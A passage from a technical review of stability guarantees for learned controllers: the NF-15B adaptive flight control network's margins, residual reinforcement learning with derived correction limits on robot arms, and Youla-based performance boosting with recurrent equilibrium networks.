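Each margin allows for only one kind of change at a time, whereas the small-gain theorem covers changes in gain and timing together. Even so, the margins are useful because engineers can estimate them from flight data. Bosworth reports these values for the F-15's pitch loop:

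| Canard multiplier | Gain margin without network | Gain margin with network | Phase margin without network | Phase margin with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −5.3 dB | −6.3 dB | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | −3.1 dB | −6.5 dB | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | −2.5 dB | −4.6 dB | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | −1.7 dB | −5.0 dB | 17.4° | 46.3° |
| −1.75 | −0.6 dB | not yet flown | 12.4° | not yet flown |

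The gain margins are negative because they describe how far the gain can fall. At a multiplier of −1.5, an 18% loss of the loop's gain would have made the aircraft unstable without the network, compared with a 44% loss with it. The network increased the margin mainly by raising the loop's gain, which the canard failure had lowered.

The phase margin at −1.5 nearly tripled, from 17.4 to 46.3 degrees, but the loop could tolerate only about a third more delay. The higher gain also raised the frequency at which engineers measure the phase margin, from about 2 to 3.9 radians per second, and a given delay reduces the phase margin more at a higher frequency. Converted into time, the two margins are about 0.15 and 0.21 seconds.

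To obtain these figures, a pilot first flew a set of manoeuvres that trained the network, then moved the stick back and forth steadily faster. Bosworth combined the aircraft's measured response with a detailed model of the controller to reconstruct the behaviour of the cut loop. The standard margins apply only to a loop with constant gains, so he fixed the weights at their average values during the frequency sweep. The table therefore describes the network at those average weights, although the real weights varied.

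### Better tracking at the expense of stability

With the multiplier still at −1.5, the pilot repeated the frequency sweep without resetting the network. The weights kept changing, the weight on the pitch command reached its limit of −0.5, and the loop's gain continued to rise. The aircraft followed the reference model more closely, but its response began to show a resonance at about 15 radians per second (a little over two cycles per second).

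Raising the gain moves a loop away from the lower end of its stable range and towards the upper end. This increased the low-frequency margin in the table but reduced the high-frequency margin, which is how much further the gain can rise. Bosworth warns that further increases in gain could eventually make the controller interact with vibrations of the airframe. The learning rule responds only to tracking error and measures neither margin, so it would not begin to react to a lost margin until the aircraft was already oscillating.

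The engineers had met the same conflict when they designed the base policy. Bomben and colleagues report that the first version had a very high gain and handled simulated failures well, so the network had little to do. But that version did not sufficiently suppress structural vibrations, so the engineers lowered the gain. The network then had more work to do, and it did part of that work by raising the gain again.

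Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, explain why the weights tended to grow in one direction. One of the network's inputs contained the base controller's feedback term, which comes from the same tracking error as the learning signal. The two usually had the same sign, so the product e·b kept pushing the weight the same way. Signals also took four or five time steps, about 50 to 60 milliseconds, to pass between the network and the flight computer. This delay caused tracking errors that no weight could remove. The weight grew in response, and the higher gain could then cause oscillations, whose errors would make the weight grow faster.

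The dead zones and weight caps were meant to limit this growth, but a dead zone can also block learning that the aircraft needs. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) covers flights with a jammed stabilator. The network generally improved the pitch response, but in two of the three jammed positions, one of the two pilots had a roll oscillation that his own corrections sustained. Using a model with the weights frozen at their flight values, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found that moving one roll weight from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 would have restored a normal response. The network never made this change because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation.

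A later version of the network no longer took the feedback term as an input, learned more slowly during aggressive manoeuvres and had weights that decayed at every step. In turns from one bank angle to another with a jammed stabilator, the largest roll-rate error was about 7 degrees per second with this version and about 14 without a network. On a scale where lower is better, pilots gave precise formation flying an average rating of 4 without a network, 5 with the original and 3 with the new one. The ratings were few, but they agree with the measured errors. They also show that the original network, with all its limits in place, could make a damaged aircraft harder to fly.

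### What the stability proof covered

The project had a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the network's weights would remain bounded. Burken and colleagues credit it to earlier work by Rysdyk and Calise. Nguyen, in *Hybrid Adaptive Flight Control with Model Inversion Adaptation*, gives their learning rule and works through a proof for an extended version of the controller. The Lyapunov function adds the squared tracking error to the squared distance between the weights and their ideal values, with suitable scaling. Without the extension, the argument shows that this function falls whenever the tracking error is larger than

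p(2Δ + L|W*|²)/q.

Here |W*| is the size of the ideal weights, Δ is the largest error that would remain with those weights, L is the strength of the damping term, and p and q are constants that depend on the base controller's feedback. Since the function falls whenever the error is large, the error cannot grow without limit.

An engineer would need values for Δ and |W*| to turn this into a limit on the aircraft's motion, and both depend on damage that has not happened yet. The proof therefore gives no maximum acceleration, and a bounded error can still break an airframe. The proof also allows the weights to keep moving inside a bounded region, as they did during the second frequency sweep.

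The proof also does not cover the high-frequency margin, because Nguyen's equations for the tracking error leave out delay, actuator lag and structural bending. The learning rate G does not appear in the threshold above, and the proof allows any positive value. On a real aircraft, Nguyen explains, fast learning can produce high-frequency oscillations that excite these omitted dynamics. Increasing the learning rate improves tracking but makes the system less robust.

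Rysdyk and Calise (2005), in *Robust Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control for Consistent Handling Qualities*, state the assumptions of a closely related proof for a tiltrotor aircraft. The pilot's commands and their rates of change must be bounded. The error in the aircraft model must also be a contraction with respect to the network's output, meaning that any change in the output changes the error by a smaller amount. For a single control surface, this requires the surface to push in the direction the model predicts, with less than twice the predicted strength. They note that researchers had paid less attention to robustness against unmodelled dynamics, and they extend their method to allow for actuators that the model omits.

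The proof does not cover a hardover, because a failed processor no longer follows the learning rule. The floating limiter protects against hardovers, but it lets slow changes through, so it could not be relied on to stop a gradual rise in gain. To prevent that rise, Bosworth suggested feeding a measurement of the stability margin into the learning rule. He also suggested letting the reference model adapt, so that a damaged aircraft would have an easier response to match and the network would need less gain.

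## Robot arms with learned residual policies

The F-15's engineers tuned their limiter in simulation because the network's stability proof did not yield a usable limit. Most designers who add a learned correction to a robot arm also set its limit by trial, though they can instead derive one from a proof about the base policy. A controller published in September 2026 uses a derived limit, and its constants show how much the guarantee weakens with each extra unit of authority given to the correction.

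### Residual reinforcement learning

Two groups proposed the method in December 2018. In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) write the combined policy as π(s) + f(s), where s is the state, π is the base policy and f is a neural network. They train f by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error process that favours actions leading to reward. They treat the base policy as part of the environment, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train f without access to the inner workings of π.

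In one of six simulated tasks, a hand-written policy pushes a block to a target. When the friction coefficient is lowered from 1.0 to 0.18, the same push sends the block off the table. After a million simulated training steps, the residual had corrected the push. A network trained from scratch for the same number of steps never touched the block.

Silver and colleagues took two precautions to try to keep their method from ever making a good base policy worse. They started the last layer of the learned correction f at zero, as in *Residual Compliant Policy*, so that training began with the base policy unchanged. They also held f fixed until the critic, a separate network that estimates the future reward of an action, was reasonably accurate, because a poor critic can make even a perfect policy worse. Neither precaution limits what f learns later in training, and the paper gives no guarantee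 for the final policy.

In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018), Johannink, Bahl and colleagues tested the idea on a real arm, which had to slot a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. A hand-built base controller moved the gripper, and a learned residual added corrections that also used the blocks' positions. With the standing blocks straight, the base controller succeeded in all 20 attempts, both alone and with the residual. When the researchers rotated the blocks at random by up to 20 degrees, the base controller succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts alone and 15 of 20 with the residual. Training took under three hours.

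Johannink and colleagues point out that a well-designed base controller makes the robot's own errors shrink exponentially, but they state this for a system without the learned part. The learned part adds another feedback path, because it responds to the blocks and the robot's motion affects them.

Newer work often uses a base policy with no stability proof. *VLaRL* (2026), for example, trains a residual in simulation for a frozen vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements.

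### Limits set by hand

*Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) limits the size of the residual by using a squashing function to keep each component between −1 and 1, then multiplying the result by a constant α. Early in training, the robot uses the residual on only a few steps, and the proportion gradually rises to all of them. The base policies are large networks trained on demonstrations. On eight simulated tasks, including inserting a peg with 3 millimetres of clearance, the residual raised the base policies' success rates to nearly 100% wherever there was room for improvement.

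α is meant to make training work. A robot that moves at random almost never completes a precise task, so the algorithm gets almost no reward to learn from. Any α between 0.03 and 0.1 eventually gave similar success rates for stacking cubes, as did any α between 0.1 and 0.5 for pushing a chair. Smaller values can leave the residual too weak to fix the base policy's mistakes, while larger ones slow learning down. Yuan and colleagues start from the typical size of the demonstrated actions and adjust α by trial. They prove nothing about stability. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reuses their α for each task.

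In *SUN* (2026), an AI agent adjusts the training settings. It is instructed to introduce the residual more slowly if the success rate collapses after a peak, and to lower the residual's final share if the collapse comes late. It may change a setting by at most half of its current value at a time, and may tighten the limits on actions only if training shows signs of collapse or instability. These rules are sensible for training, but they respond to a failure only after it has happened, which is acceptable in a simulator but much less so on a real arm.

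An amplitude limit also sets the same maximum correction in every state. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) drops the limit for that reason. Its network takes the base action as an input and outputs the final action directly, so it can stay close to the base policy in some states and move far from it in others. However, a safety proof can no longer rely on a fixed limit on the correction.

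*Adaptive control of a mechatronic system using constrained residual reinforcement learning* (2021) proposes a different remedy, limiting the correction to a fraction of the base action. In the one-variable loop x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), the base action is −0.7x. A correction of at most half that size keeps the total action between −0.35x and −1.05x, so the loop multiplies the state by between 0.15 and 0.85 at each step and is stable whatever the network learns. In this loop, a relative limit is equivalent to a limit on the correction's gain. The loop is stable for fractions up to about 71%, and the state stays in the safe range for fractions up to about 57%.

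The paper uses Lyapunov theory to prove stability for a broad class of mechatronic systems (machines that combine mechanics with electronic control). It also tests the method on a slider-crank, a mechanism that converts rotation into back-and-forth motion. But a relative limit acts as a gain limit only if the base action is zero at the target, which is not true of every controller. If a shoulder motor needs 10 newton metres of torque just to hold an arm level, a 20% limit allows a correction of 2 newton metres even when the arm is at its target. Designers could avoid this by setting the limit as a fraction of only the part of the base action that responds to the error.

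### A limit on the direction of the correction

In *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) train a residual while the robot is running, after a sudden change such as a heavier load or a slippery floor. Their Stability Alignment Gate caps the residual overall and in each joint, and also shrinks it in any joint where it pushes against the base action. The residual's gain rises while the robot is performing badly and falls as it recovers.

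This experiment tested which parts of the gate mattered, using a simulated four-legged robot whose friction with the ground suddenly rose to 2.1 times its normal value. The table shows how many steps the robot took to regain half of its lost performance. The columns differ in the number of fixed features the residual uses to build its output.

| Limits on the residual | 1,000 features | 2,500 features | 10,000 features |
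|---|---|---|---|
| None | not within 4,500 | not within 4,500 | not within 4,500 |
| Size | 3,751 | 3,834 | 777 |
| Size and direction | 451 | 448 | 489 |
| Full gate | 201 | 189 | 339 |

The frozen policy alone did not recover within 4,500 steps either. More features helped a great deal when the residual had only a size limit, but they made little difference or slowed recovery when the gate also restricted its direction. In a separate test with 15% more mass, removing the direction restriction lengthened recovery from 168 steps to 3,367.

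Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that the gate never enlarges the residual and that it shrinks the opposing part while leaving the rest unchanged. They state that this is not a stability theorem. They assume that the base policy is input-to-state stable near its training conditions, which they call an empirical assumption that nobody has certified for the network. In their most severe test, the robot failed both with and without the residual.

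The direction rule also relies on the base action still being roughly correct after the change. Suppose the motor in the one-variable loop becomes 3.5 times stronger. The base action then multiplies the state by 1.2 − 2.45 = −1.25, and the loop oscillates with growing swings. Pushing less hard would fix this, but it requires a correction that opposes the base action. The gate would shrink that correction and let through one that made the swings worse.

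On a real arm with weakened actuators, adding the residual cut the average recovery time from 498 steps to 401. Each condition had only ten trials, with standard deviations of about 200 steps, so the difference is about as large as its standard error if the trials are treated as independent. The simulations are therefore much stronger evidence than the hardware trials.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation*, prove two bounds on a residual correction for a humanoid robot. The first is that if the KL divergence between the combined policy and the base policy is at most ε in every state, the average correction is at most √(2ελ), where λ is the largest variance of the policy's random noise. With noise of standard deviation 0.2 and ε = 0.01, this limit is about 0.028. The second bound limits how quickly the correction can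 change as the state changes. However, training only penalizes the KL divergence averaged over visited states, so it does not enforce ε in every state. Neither bound includes the gain of the base loop, which the small-gain theorem needs to give a guarantee.

### Deriving a limit from the base controller's proof

In *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) start with a base policy for a six-joint robot arm whose hand has to follow a moving target. The policy combines two standard methods, one of which is model predictive control. Fifty times a second, a computer uses a model of the arm to find the sequence of torques with the lowest predicted penalty over a short horizon, then applies the first torques in that sequence. The penalty depends mainly on the hand's distance from its target, with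 smaller terms for joint speed and torque.

The other method is a disturbance observer. It calculates the torque that would explain the arm's measured motion and subtracts the torque that the controller actually sent. The difference is its estimate of the outside disturbance, which the controller then cancels. Because the measurements are noisy, the observer smooths this estimate with a filter whose cutoff is about 1.8 cycles per second. As a result, it misses much of any faster disturbance and reacts late to slower ones.

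The learned correction has to supply the torque that the observer misses. Kim and colleagues train it in a simulator with oscillating torques of up to 2 newton metres (N·m), loads of up to 3 kilograms, varying friction, and brief knocks of 2 to 8 N·m. The reward is highest when the network's output matches the missing torque. A second network uses the last second of data to identify the type of disturbance.

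To limit the correction, they treat the controller's own cost as a Lyapunov function. Let x be the tracking error, a list of 12 numbers for the errors in the six joint angles and the six joint speeds, and let |x| be its length. V(x) is the lowest predicted cost starting from that error. Once the arm has carried out the first step of its plan, the rest of the plan is still available, and the controller needs only one new step at the far end. If the penalty on the plan's final state is large enough to cover that new step, the cost must fall by at least the cost of the step just taken. Kim and colleagues assume that this holds and that each step costs at least c|x|², for some constant c. Without disturbances, then,

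V(next) − V(now) ≤ −c|x|².

Now let d be the torque that the observer missed. It changes the next state, and they assume that this raises the next cost by at most γ for each unit of torque. That gives

V(next) − V(now) ≤ −c|x|² + γ|d|,

which is an input-to-state stability condition. Far from the target, the controller's pull, c|x|², outweighs the disturbance.

The designer next chooses a radius r within which the error should settle. At an error of r, the pull lowers the cost by cr², enough to cancel a missed torque of cr²/γ. Kim and colleagues reserve this amount for disturbances.

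Finally, the network adds a torque v. In the worst case v points the same way as the disturbance, and the two sizes add up to |d| + |v|. As long as |d| stays within the reserve, the cost cannot rise if cr² + γ|v| ≤ c|x|². Rearranging gives the limit on the correction:

|v| ≤ (c/γ)(|x|² − r²).

Within the radius r, the limit is zero, so the network has no influence. Outside it, software scales down any torque that exceeds the limit without changing its direction. Calculating the limit requires only the current error and three constants, not a measurement of the disturbance or any knowledge of the network. The limit follows the same logic as the condition δ ≤ γα/L in Cao and colleagues' controller, but it reserves part of the base policy's margin for disturbances and lets the correction use all the rest.

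### The price of useful authority

Kim and colleagues estimate c = 9.65 and γ = 2.02, and set r = 0.05. At an error of 0.1, which they consider typical during recovery from a disturbance, the limit is 4.78 × (0.01 − 0.0025), or about 0.04 N·m. The torques to be cancelled reach 1 N·m or more, so a network restricted to this limit is harmless mainly because its corrections are too small to have much effect.

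They give two reasons why the limit is so strict. The constants combine the controller's weakest pull with the cost's highest sensitivity, although these generally occur in different states. The proof also assumes that the network adds to the disturbance, although its training rewards counteracting it.

The choice of Lyapunov function probably adds to the problem. V behaves roughly like the square of the error, so a push should change it less near the target than far away, but the proof uses the same γ everywhere. In the one-variable loop with V = x², the base policy reduces V by 0.75x² at each step, and within the safe range one unit of action changes V by at most 2. The same argument then limits the correction to 0.375x². At x = 0.1 this is 0.00375, while the true stability limit, 0.5|x|, is 0.05, about 13 times as large. Repeating the argument with V = |x| gives the true limit exactly.

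Lyapunov-based filters can be similarly strict. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) reports that on arms with many joints, one such filter intervened in the learned policy's actions up to about 70% of the time.

Kim and colleagues multiply the limit by 3.5 and cap it at 3.0 N·m. The table shows both versions of the limit for several error sizes.

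| Size of the error | Exact limit (N·m) | Relaxed limit (N·m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| 0.43 | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| 0.79 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.00 | 4.8 | 3.0 |

Between errors of 0.05 and 0.79, the relaxed limit allows more than the proof does. From 0.79 upwards, the cap is at least as strict as the exact limit and the proof applies again. The certified radius therefore grows from r to

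√(r² + γ × 3.0/c).

Kim and colleagues give this formula but not its value, which works out from their constants to about 0.79, nearly 16 times the original radius of 0.05. If the whole error were in the angle of one joint, 0.05 would be about 3 degrees and 0.79 about 45 degrees. For an arm reaching half a metre from its shoulder, a 45-degree error at the shoulder puts the hand almost 40 centimetres from its target.

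The factor of 3.5 does not appear in the formula. Any factor above 1 gives the same radius, because only the cap determines where the proof applies again, although Kim and colleagues describe the factor as trading a tighter certified region for more authority. Lowering the cap to 1.0 N·m would reduce the radius to about 0.46. The network could still have 1 N·m of authority at an error of 0.25, but it could not cancel the larger disturbances.

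### How the limit performed

To test the relaxed limit against a bad policy, Kim and colleagues replaced the network in simulation with one that always pushed as hard as it could in the direction of the disturbance. The limit kept the error within the theoretical bound, whereas without it the error grew far beyond that of the base policy alone. Pushing with the disturbance is the worst choice in the proof's one-step inequality but may not be the worst over many steps. Sontag's robot arm becomes unstable when bounded movements of its target excite a resonance, so an adversary that timed its pushes would be a harder test.

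They also gradually increased an oscillating disturbance. The relaxed limit rose and fell with the tracking error and was always high enough for the network to cancel the disturbance torque. The exact limit would have been too low for most of the run. They chose the factor of 3.5 based on this test, so it came from trial as much as α does in *Policy Decorator*. Unlike in *Policy Decorator*, though, Kim and colleagues can calculate how the added authority affects the guarantee.

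The limit also improved training. Without it, the reward collapsed partway through and took tens of training rounds to recover. The limit prevented this, and the final policy had a higher reward and cancelled disturbances more accurately. Early in training, a network tries many bad actions, and the limit stops the worst of them from ruining whole episodes. Yuan and colleagues found the same benefit with an amplitude limit and no proof, so the training result supports limiting authority in general but doesn't test the certificate.

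Kim and colleagues then moved the policy to a real arm without retraining it. Before training, they had adjusted the simulated arm's friction, mass and other properties until its observer readings matched the real arm's. The real arm had to trace a circle and a figure of eight while carrying a 500-gram weight and resisting an oscillating torque. Over ten trials, the average error fell from 25.68 to 18.54 millimetres (27.8%) on the circle and from 27.77 to 23.12 millimetres on the figure of eight. The trial-to-trial standard deviations were at most about 0.3 millimetres, so chance is very unlikely to explain either result. The benefit was greatest when the joints moved fast.

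In another experiment, a crank shook the base of the arm 2.5 times a second, a disturbance that was not part of the training. The error in the shape of the circle fell from 16.06 to 9.96 millimetres. Kim and colleagues note that the shaking reaches the joints as an oscillating torque within the range of frequencies used in training, so the network had trained on similar torques. They have not yet tested tasks that involve contact with objects, where the torques could be quite different.

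### Where the certificate is weak

The reserve for disturbances is cr²/γ, or only about 0.012 N·m. The oscillating torques in training are up to 170 times as large, and although the observer cancels part of them, the remainder is still on the order of newton metres. Under the exact limit, the proof fails if disturbances exceed the reserve by any amount. The permitted correction grows as fast as the controller's pull, so in the worst case the cost could rise at every error, however large.

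The cap is what prevents this. If the missed torque is D and the correction is never larger than A, the controller's pull wins whenever the error exceeds

√(γ(D + A)/c).

For a missed torque of 1 N·m, this radius is 0.46 with no correction, 0.65 with a correction of up to 1 N·m, and 0.91 at the actual cap of 3.0. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a disturbance beyond the reserve enlarges the region in which the error settles, and they rely on the network to shrink it again by cancelling most of the disturbance. This may well happen in practice, but only if the network has learned its task, and the certificate was supposed to hold without that condition.

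Even when the disturbance stays within the reserve, the exact limit does not guarantee that the error will shrink until it reaches the certified region, although Kim and colleagues conclude that it will. When the correction uses its full allowance in the worst direction, the two sides of the inequality cancel, and the proof shows only that V does not rise. The arm could therefore stay at a constant error indefinitely. The one-variable loop has the same borderline case at v = 0.5x, where the error stays constant. Limiting the correction to 90% of the exact limit would fix this, since V would then have to fall by at least a tenth of c(|x|² − r²) at each step.

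The constants c and γ are estimates from simulation, not true bounds either. Kim and colleagues recorded how much V fell relative to |x|² without disturbances and took the 10th percentile as c. They estimated γ in a similar way with disturbances and took the 90th percentile. So in about a tenth of the undisturbed samples V fell less than the proof assumes, and in up to a tenth of the others the disturbance affected V more than γ allows. A Lyapunov argument needs both inequalities to hold in every state of the region, because the system can spend a long time in states where they fail. Using the lowest recorded value for c and the highest for γ would be safer, but it would make the limit stricter and still cover only the states visited.

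The proof applies in a region near the target, away from postures in which the arm loses the ability to move in some direction. Kim and colleagues assume that this region exists because, they say, calculating it is intractable for an arm with six joints. Nobody has shown that it is wide enough to contain an error of 0.79. Kim and colleagues also assume that the controller's final-state penalty, which they set at five times the ordinary cost of a step, is large enough for the cost to fall.

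The cost function is a more basic problem. The proof requires every step to cost at least c|x|², where x includes the errors in all six joint angles. But the controller's cost measures the position of the hand, which has only three coordinates. An arm with six joints can usually move its elbow or wrist while keeping its hand in place, so the joint errors can be large while the position cost is zero. The remaining terms don't fix this, because they penalise speed and torque rather than their deviation from the planned motion. Even when the arm follows a moving target perfectly, these terms add a cost for its speed and for the torque that holds it up, whereas the proof requires V to be zero when the error is zero. A cost based on the 12 tracking errors, with torque measured relative to the value needed for the planned motion, would fit the proof much better. The controller would then have to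 hold a particular posture as well as follow the target with its hand.

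## Corrections that keep the loop stable by construction

Kim and colleagues' limit on the robot arm's correction is strict partly because the correction both responds to the tracking error and changes it. A designer can avoid this extra feedback loop by giving the correction only signals it cannot influence. A disturbance such as a gust of wind is one such signal, because it does not depend on how the controller reacts. Few controllers can measure disturbances directly, but one with a good model can work out each disturbance a moment later from the difference between the predicted and actual outcomes.

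*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to the mid-1970s, when Youla and Kučera separately found a way to write down every linear controller that stabilises a given linear system. Their method, the *Youla parameterization*, starts from one stabilising controller and expresses all the others through a single stable system, which the designer can choose freely. Recent versions use a neural network for that system.

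### The reconstructed disturbance

With its base policy in place, the one-variable loop is x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + v(t) + w(t), where v is the correction and w the disturbance. At time t, the controller knows the new state, the previous state and the previous correction. It can therefore calculate

ŵ(t) = x(t) − 0.5x(t−1) − v(t−1),

which equals w(t−1), the disturbance from one step earlier. The previous correction is part of x(t), but the formula subtracts it again, so ŵ does not depend on anything the correction has done.

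Now let the correction be v(t) = qŵ(t). The loop becomes

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t) + qw(t−1).

The state is still multiplied by 0.5 at each step, whatever the value of q. A large q makes the loop respond strongly to each disturbance, but the response decays as quickly as before.

The best choice is q = −0.5, which cancels the half of each disturbance that would otherwise carry over into the next state. It produces the same loop as v = −0.5x, the correction that lay exactly at the small-gain limit, but here stability doesn't require a limit on the gain.

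The small-gain theorem could not certify most of these corrections if we treated them as ordinary feedback from the state. In that form, the correction is v(t) = q(x(t) − 0.5x(t−1) − v(t−1)), which has no finite gain when q is above 1. If it ran on a slightly inaccurate recording of the state, its output would grow without limit, because each action returns in the next one multiplied by −q. In the real loop, the new state x(t) contains a matching v(t−1) term that cancels this growth. The cancellation requires an exact model, which is the method's main weakness.

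### A construction for any stable base system

*Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) gives the construction for nonlinear systems. The task, called *performance boosting*, is to improve how a stable system behaves before it settles, while keeping it stable.

The system is x = F(x, v) + w, where x, v and w are whole signals over time and F includes the base policy. The controller runs a copy of F, computes ŵ = x − F(x, v), and sets v = M(ŵ). M is a learned system that may be nonlinear and have memory. It only has to be stable, meaning that an input of finite size always gives an output of finite size.

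In the proof, ŵ equals w because the model is exact. Since M is stable, a finite disturbance produces a finite correction. The base system receives both, so its state is finite too. The correction never affects its own input, so the proof doesn't need to multiply gains around a loop, and M can have any finite gain.

The base system must keep its state finite under every finite correction, as well as under ordinary disturbances. Sontag's robot arm would not meet this requirement because of its resonance.

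### Recurrent equilibrium networks

For the guarantee to hold during training, M has to be stable for every setting of its weights. For example, a network with a single memory cell m that updates as m(t+1) = a·m(t) + b·ŵ(t) is stable when a lies between −1 and 1. Instead of training a directly, we can train an unrestricted number θ and set a = tanh(θ), which always lies in that range, so the network is stable for every θ. If we also set b = g(1 − |a|), the gain from ŵ to m is always g.

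Revay, Wang and Manchester do this for a much larger class of networks in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (2021). A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) combines a linear memory with a layer of neurons whose response has a slope between 0 and 1. This slope limit gives an integral quadratic constraint. The constraint and a matrix inequality on the weights together imply that the network is *contracting*, meaning that two copies that start with different memories converge exponentially if they receive the same input. A formula turns any list of real numbers into weights that satisfy the inequality. Another version of the formula also keeps the network's gain below a chosen value.

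The neurons in a REN can depend on each other within a single time step, so running the network requires solving for mutually consistent values. Barbara and colleagues note that this can be slow in large models. *R2DN* (2025) proposes a related network that scales better.

An older approach lets training change the weights freely, then moves them back into a set known to be stable. *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System* (Wang, Barbara and colleagues, 2021) compared the training time of this approach with that of the REN. With 140 neurons, each round of training took 36.76 seconds with the older approach and 0.18 seconds with the REN.

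### Tests with an exact model

Furieri and colleagues simulated two vehicles that had to reach their targets through a narrow gap without hitting each other or the obstacles on either side. The base policy pushed each vehicle towards its target with a force proportional to the distance. This got both vehicles there but did not avoid collisions. A small REN was then trained from 100 starting positions, with penalties for distance, effort and collisions. With the trained REN, the vehicles took turns through the gap and avoided collisions. When training stopped after 25%, 50% or 75% of the planned rounds, the vehicles took worse paths but still reached their targets.

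For comparison, they trained a network of almost the same size that received the state directly and had no restriction on its weights. Its vehicles approached their targets and then moved away. The average loss, based on squared distance from the targets, was 26.60, compared with 20.94 for the stable design. The two networks differ in both their input and their weight restrictions, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

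Barbara and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on a classic control problem in which the best controller is very close to instability. Both designs added a REN to the same base policy, but the first gave the REN the raw measurement and the second gave it the difference between the measurement and its prediction. The first design was sometimes unstable during training. At two later checkpoints it seemed stable over the training period and had a lower cost than the base policy, but longer simulations showed it was unstable. The second design was stable throughout and came close to the best possible cost. A stable network can therefore still destabilize the loop if its input depends on its own earlier actions.

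### Which controllers the method can reach

Furieri and colleagues prove that restricting the correction's input rules out no good controllers, provided that the model is exact and the base policy is itself a stable system. Any controller that keeps the loop stable maps disturbances to actions in a stable way. If M is that same map, the new controller takes the same actions as the original in every situation.

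In the one-variable loop, for example, the correction v = −kx is stable for k between −0.5 and 1.5. Under that correction, the current state is a weighted sum of past disturbances:

x(t) = w(t−1) + (0.5 − k)w(t−2) + (0.5 − k)²w(t−3) + …

Multiplying this sum by −k gives the matching M. The weights of M decay to zero exactly when k is in that range, so the method can produce all of these corrections.

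Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for linear systems in which the controller measures only part of the state. The closed loops that a contracting M with finite gain can produce are exactly those that are contracting and respond smoothly to disturbances. They also prove that a large enough REN can approximate any such M as closely as desired on bounded inputs. Barbara and colleagues extend the result about closed loops to nonlinear systems in which the controller measures the whole state.

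These results assume a base policy that works from every starting state, but many real systems lack one. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* (Furieri, 2026) requires only a linear controller that works near the target. It shows that every controller that makes the system exponentially stable near the target is the sum of such a linear controller and the output of a stable learned part. However, the theorem guarantees only that the state returns to the target from some region around it. It does not give the region's size, and training could shrink the region.

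### How the size limit returns when the model is wrong

Suppose the controller's model of the one-variable system uses a growth factor of 1.1, but the true factor is 1.2. The controller now predicts 0.4x(t−1) + v(t−1), so the reconstructed disturbance is w(t−1) + 0.1x(t−1). The second term depends on the state, and therefore on earlier corrections. With v = qŵ, the loop becomes

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.1q·x(t−1) + w(t) + q·w(t−1).

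For positive q, this loop is stable only if q is below 5. At q = 5 the multipliers on the two past states add up to 1, and a steady disturbance accumulates without limit.

The small-gain theorem gives the same number. A signal going around the new loop passes through the model error, the correction and the base loop, which have gains of 0.1, |q| and 2. The product, 0.2|q|, must stay below 1, so |q| must stay below 5. In general the limit is 0.5 divided by the model error, so a model that is ten times as accurate, with an error of 0.01, allows a correction ten times as large, up to 50. The best correction for the exact model, q = −0.5, stays within the limit for any error below 1, so even a poor model is enough to guarantee stability with that correction.

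Furieri and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If γ_F is the gain of the base system and γ_Δ the gain of the model error, the loop is stable whenever the gain of M is below

1/(γ_Δ(γ_F + 1)).

For the one-variable loop with an error of 0.1, this gives 3.3 instead of 5. The general limit is lower because it also allows for errors that depend on the action, such as a motor that is weaker than the model assumes. As the model error goes to zero, the limit goes to infinity. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2026) gives a similar result for systems that must follow a changing command. The loop is stable by construction if the model is exact; otherwise, the error has to be small enough.

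Using these limits requires an upper bound on the model error, which is cumbersome to find for a general nonlinear system. Furieri and colleagues therefore did not check whether their model error was within the limit. They instead tested their vehicles with masses 10% above and below the value in the model. Both cases remained stable, but the result covers only those two masses.

*Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) calculates limits on the correction network's gain for a simulated cart balancing a pole whose mass could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2 times the cart's. The limit was about 6 for a network that received the state directly and about 60 for one that received the gap between the real state and the model's prediction. The second limit is higher because the correction affects the state much more than it affects this gap. After 250 rounds of training, a REN within the higher limit came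 within 0.55% of the cost of an optimal controller that knew the pole's mass. The REN that received the state directly performed worse.

Their other tests show why separating stability from the training objective is useful. One objective penalised only the force on the cart, so the policy with the lowest penalty would do nothing and let the pole fall. Because training was restricted to stabilising controllers, it found one that balanced the pole with little force, although the cart sometimes came to rest away from its target.

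Barbara and colleagues tested a similar cart with a much longer pole. They also filtered the network's input so that the network could respond more strongly to fast changes than to slow ones. With the filters included, the gain limit was roughly 230 times as high for the network that received prediction errors as for one that received raw measurements, which performed far worse. A third network, which received raw measurements and had no gain limit, did well for most pole masses but was unstable for the lightest poles. The instability showed clearly only in simulations much longer than those used in training.

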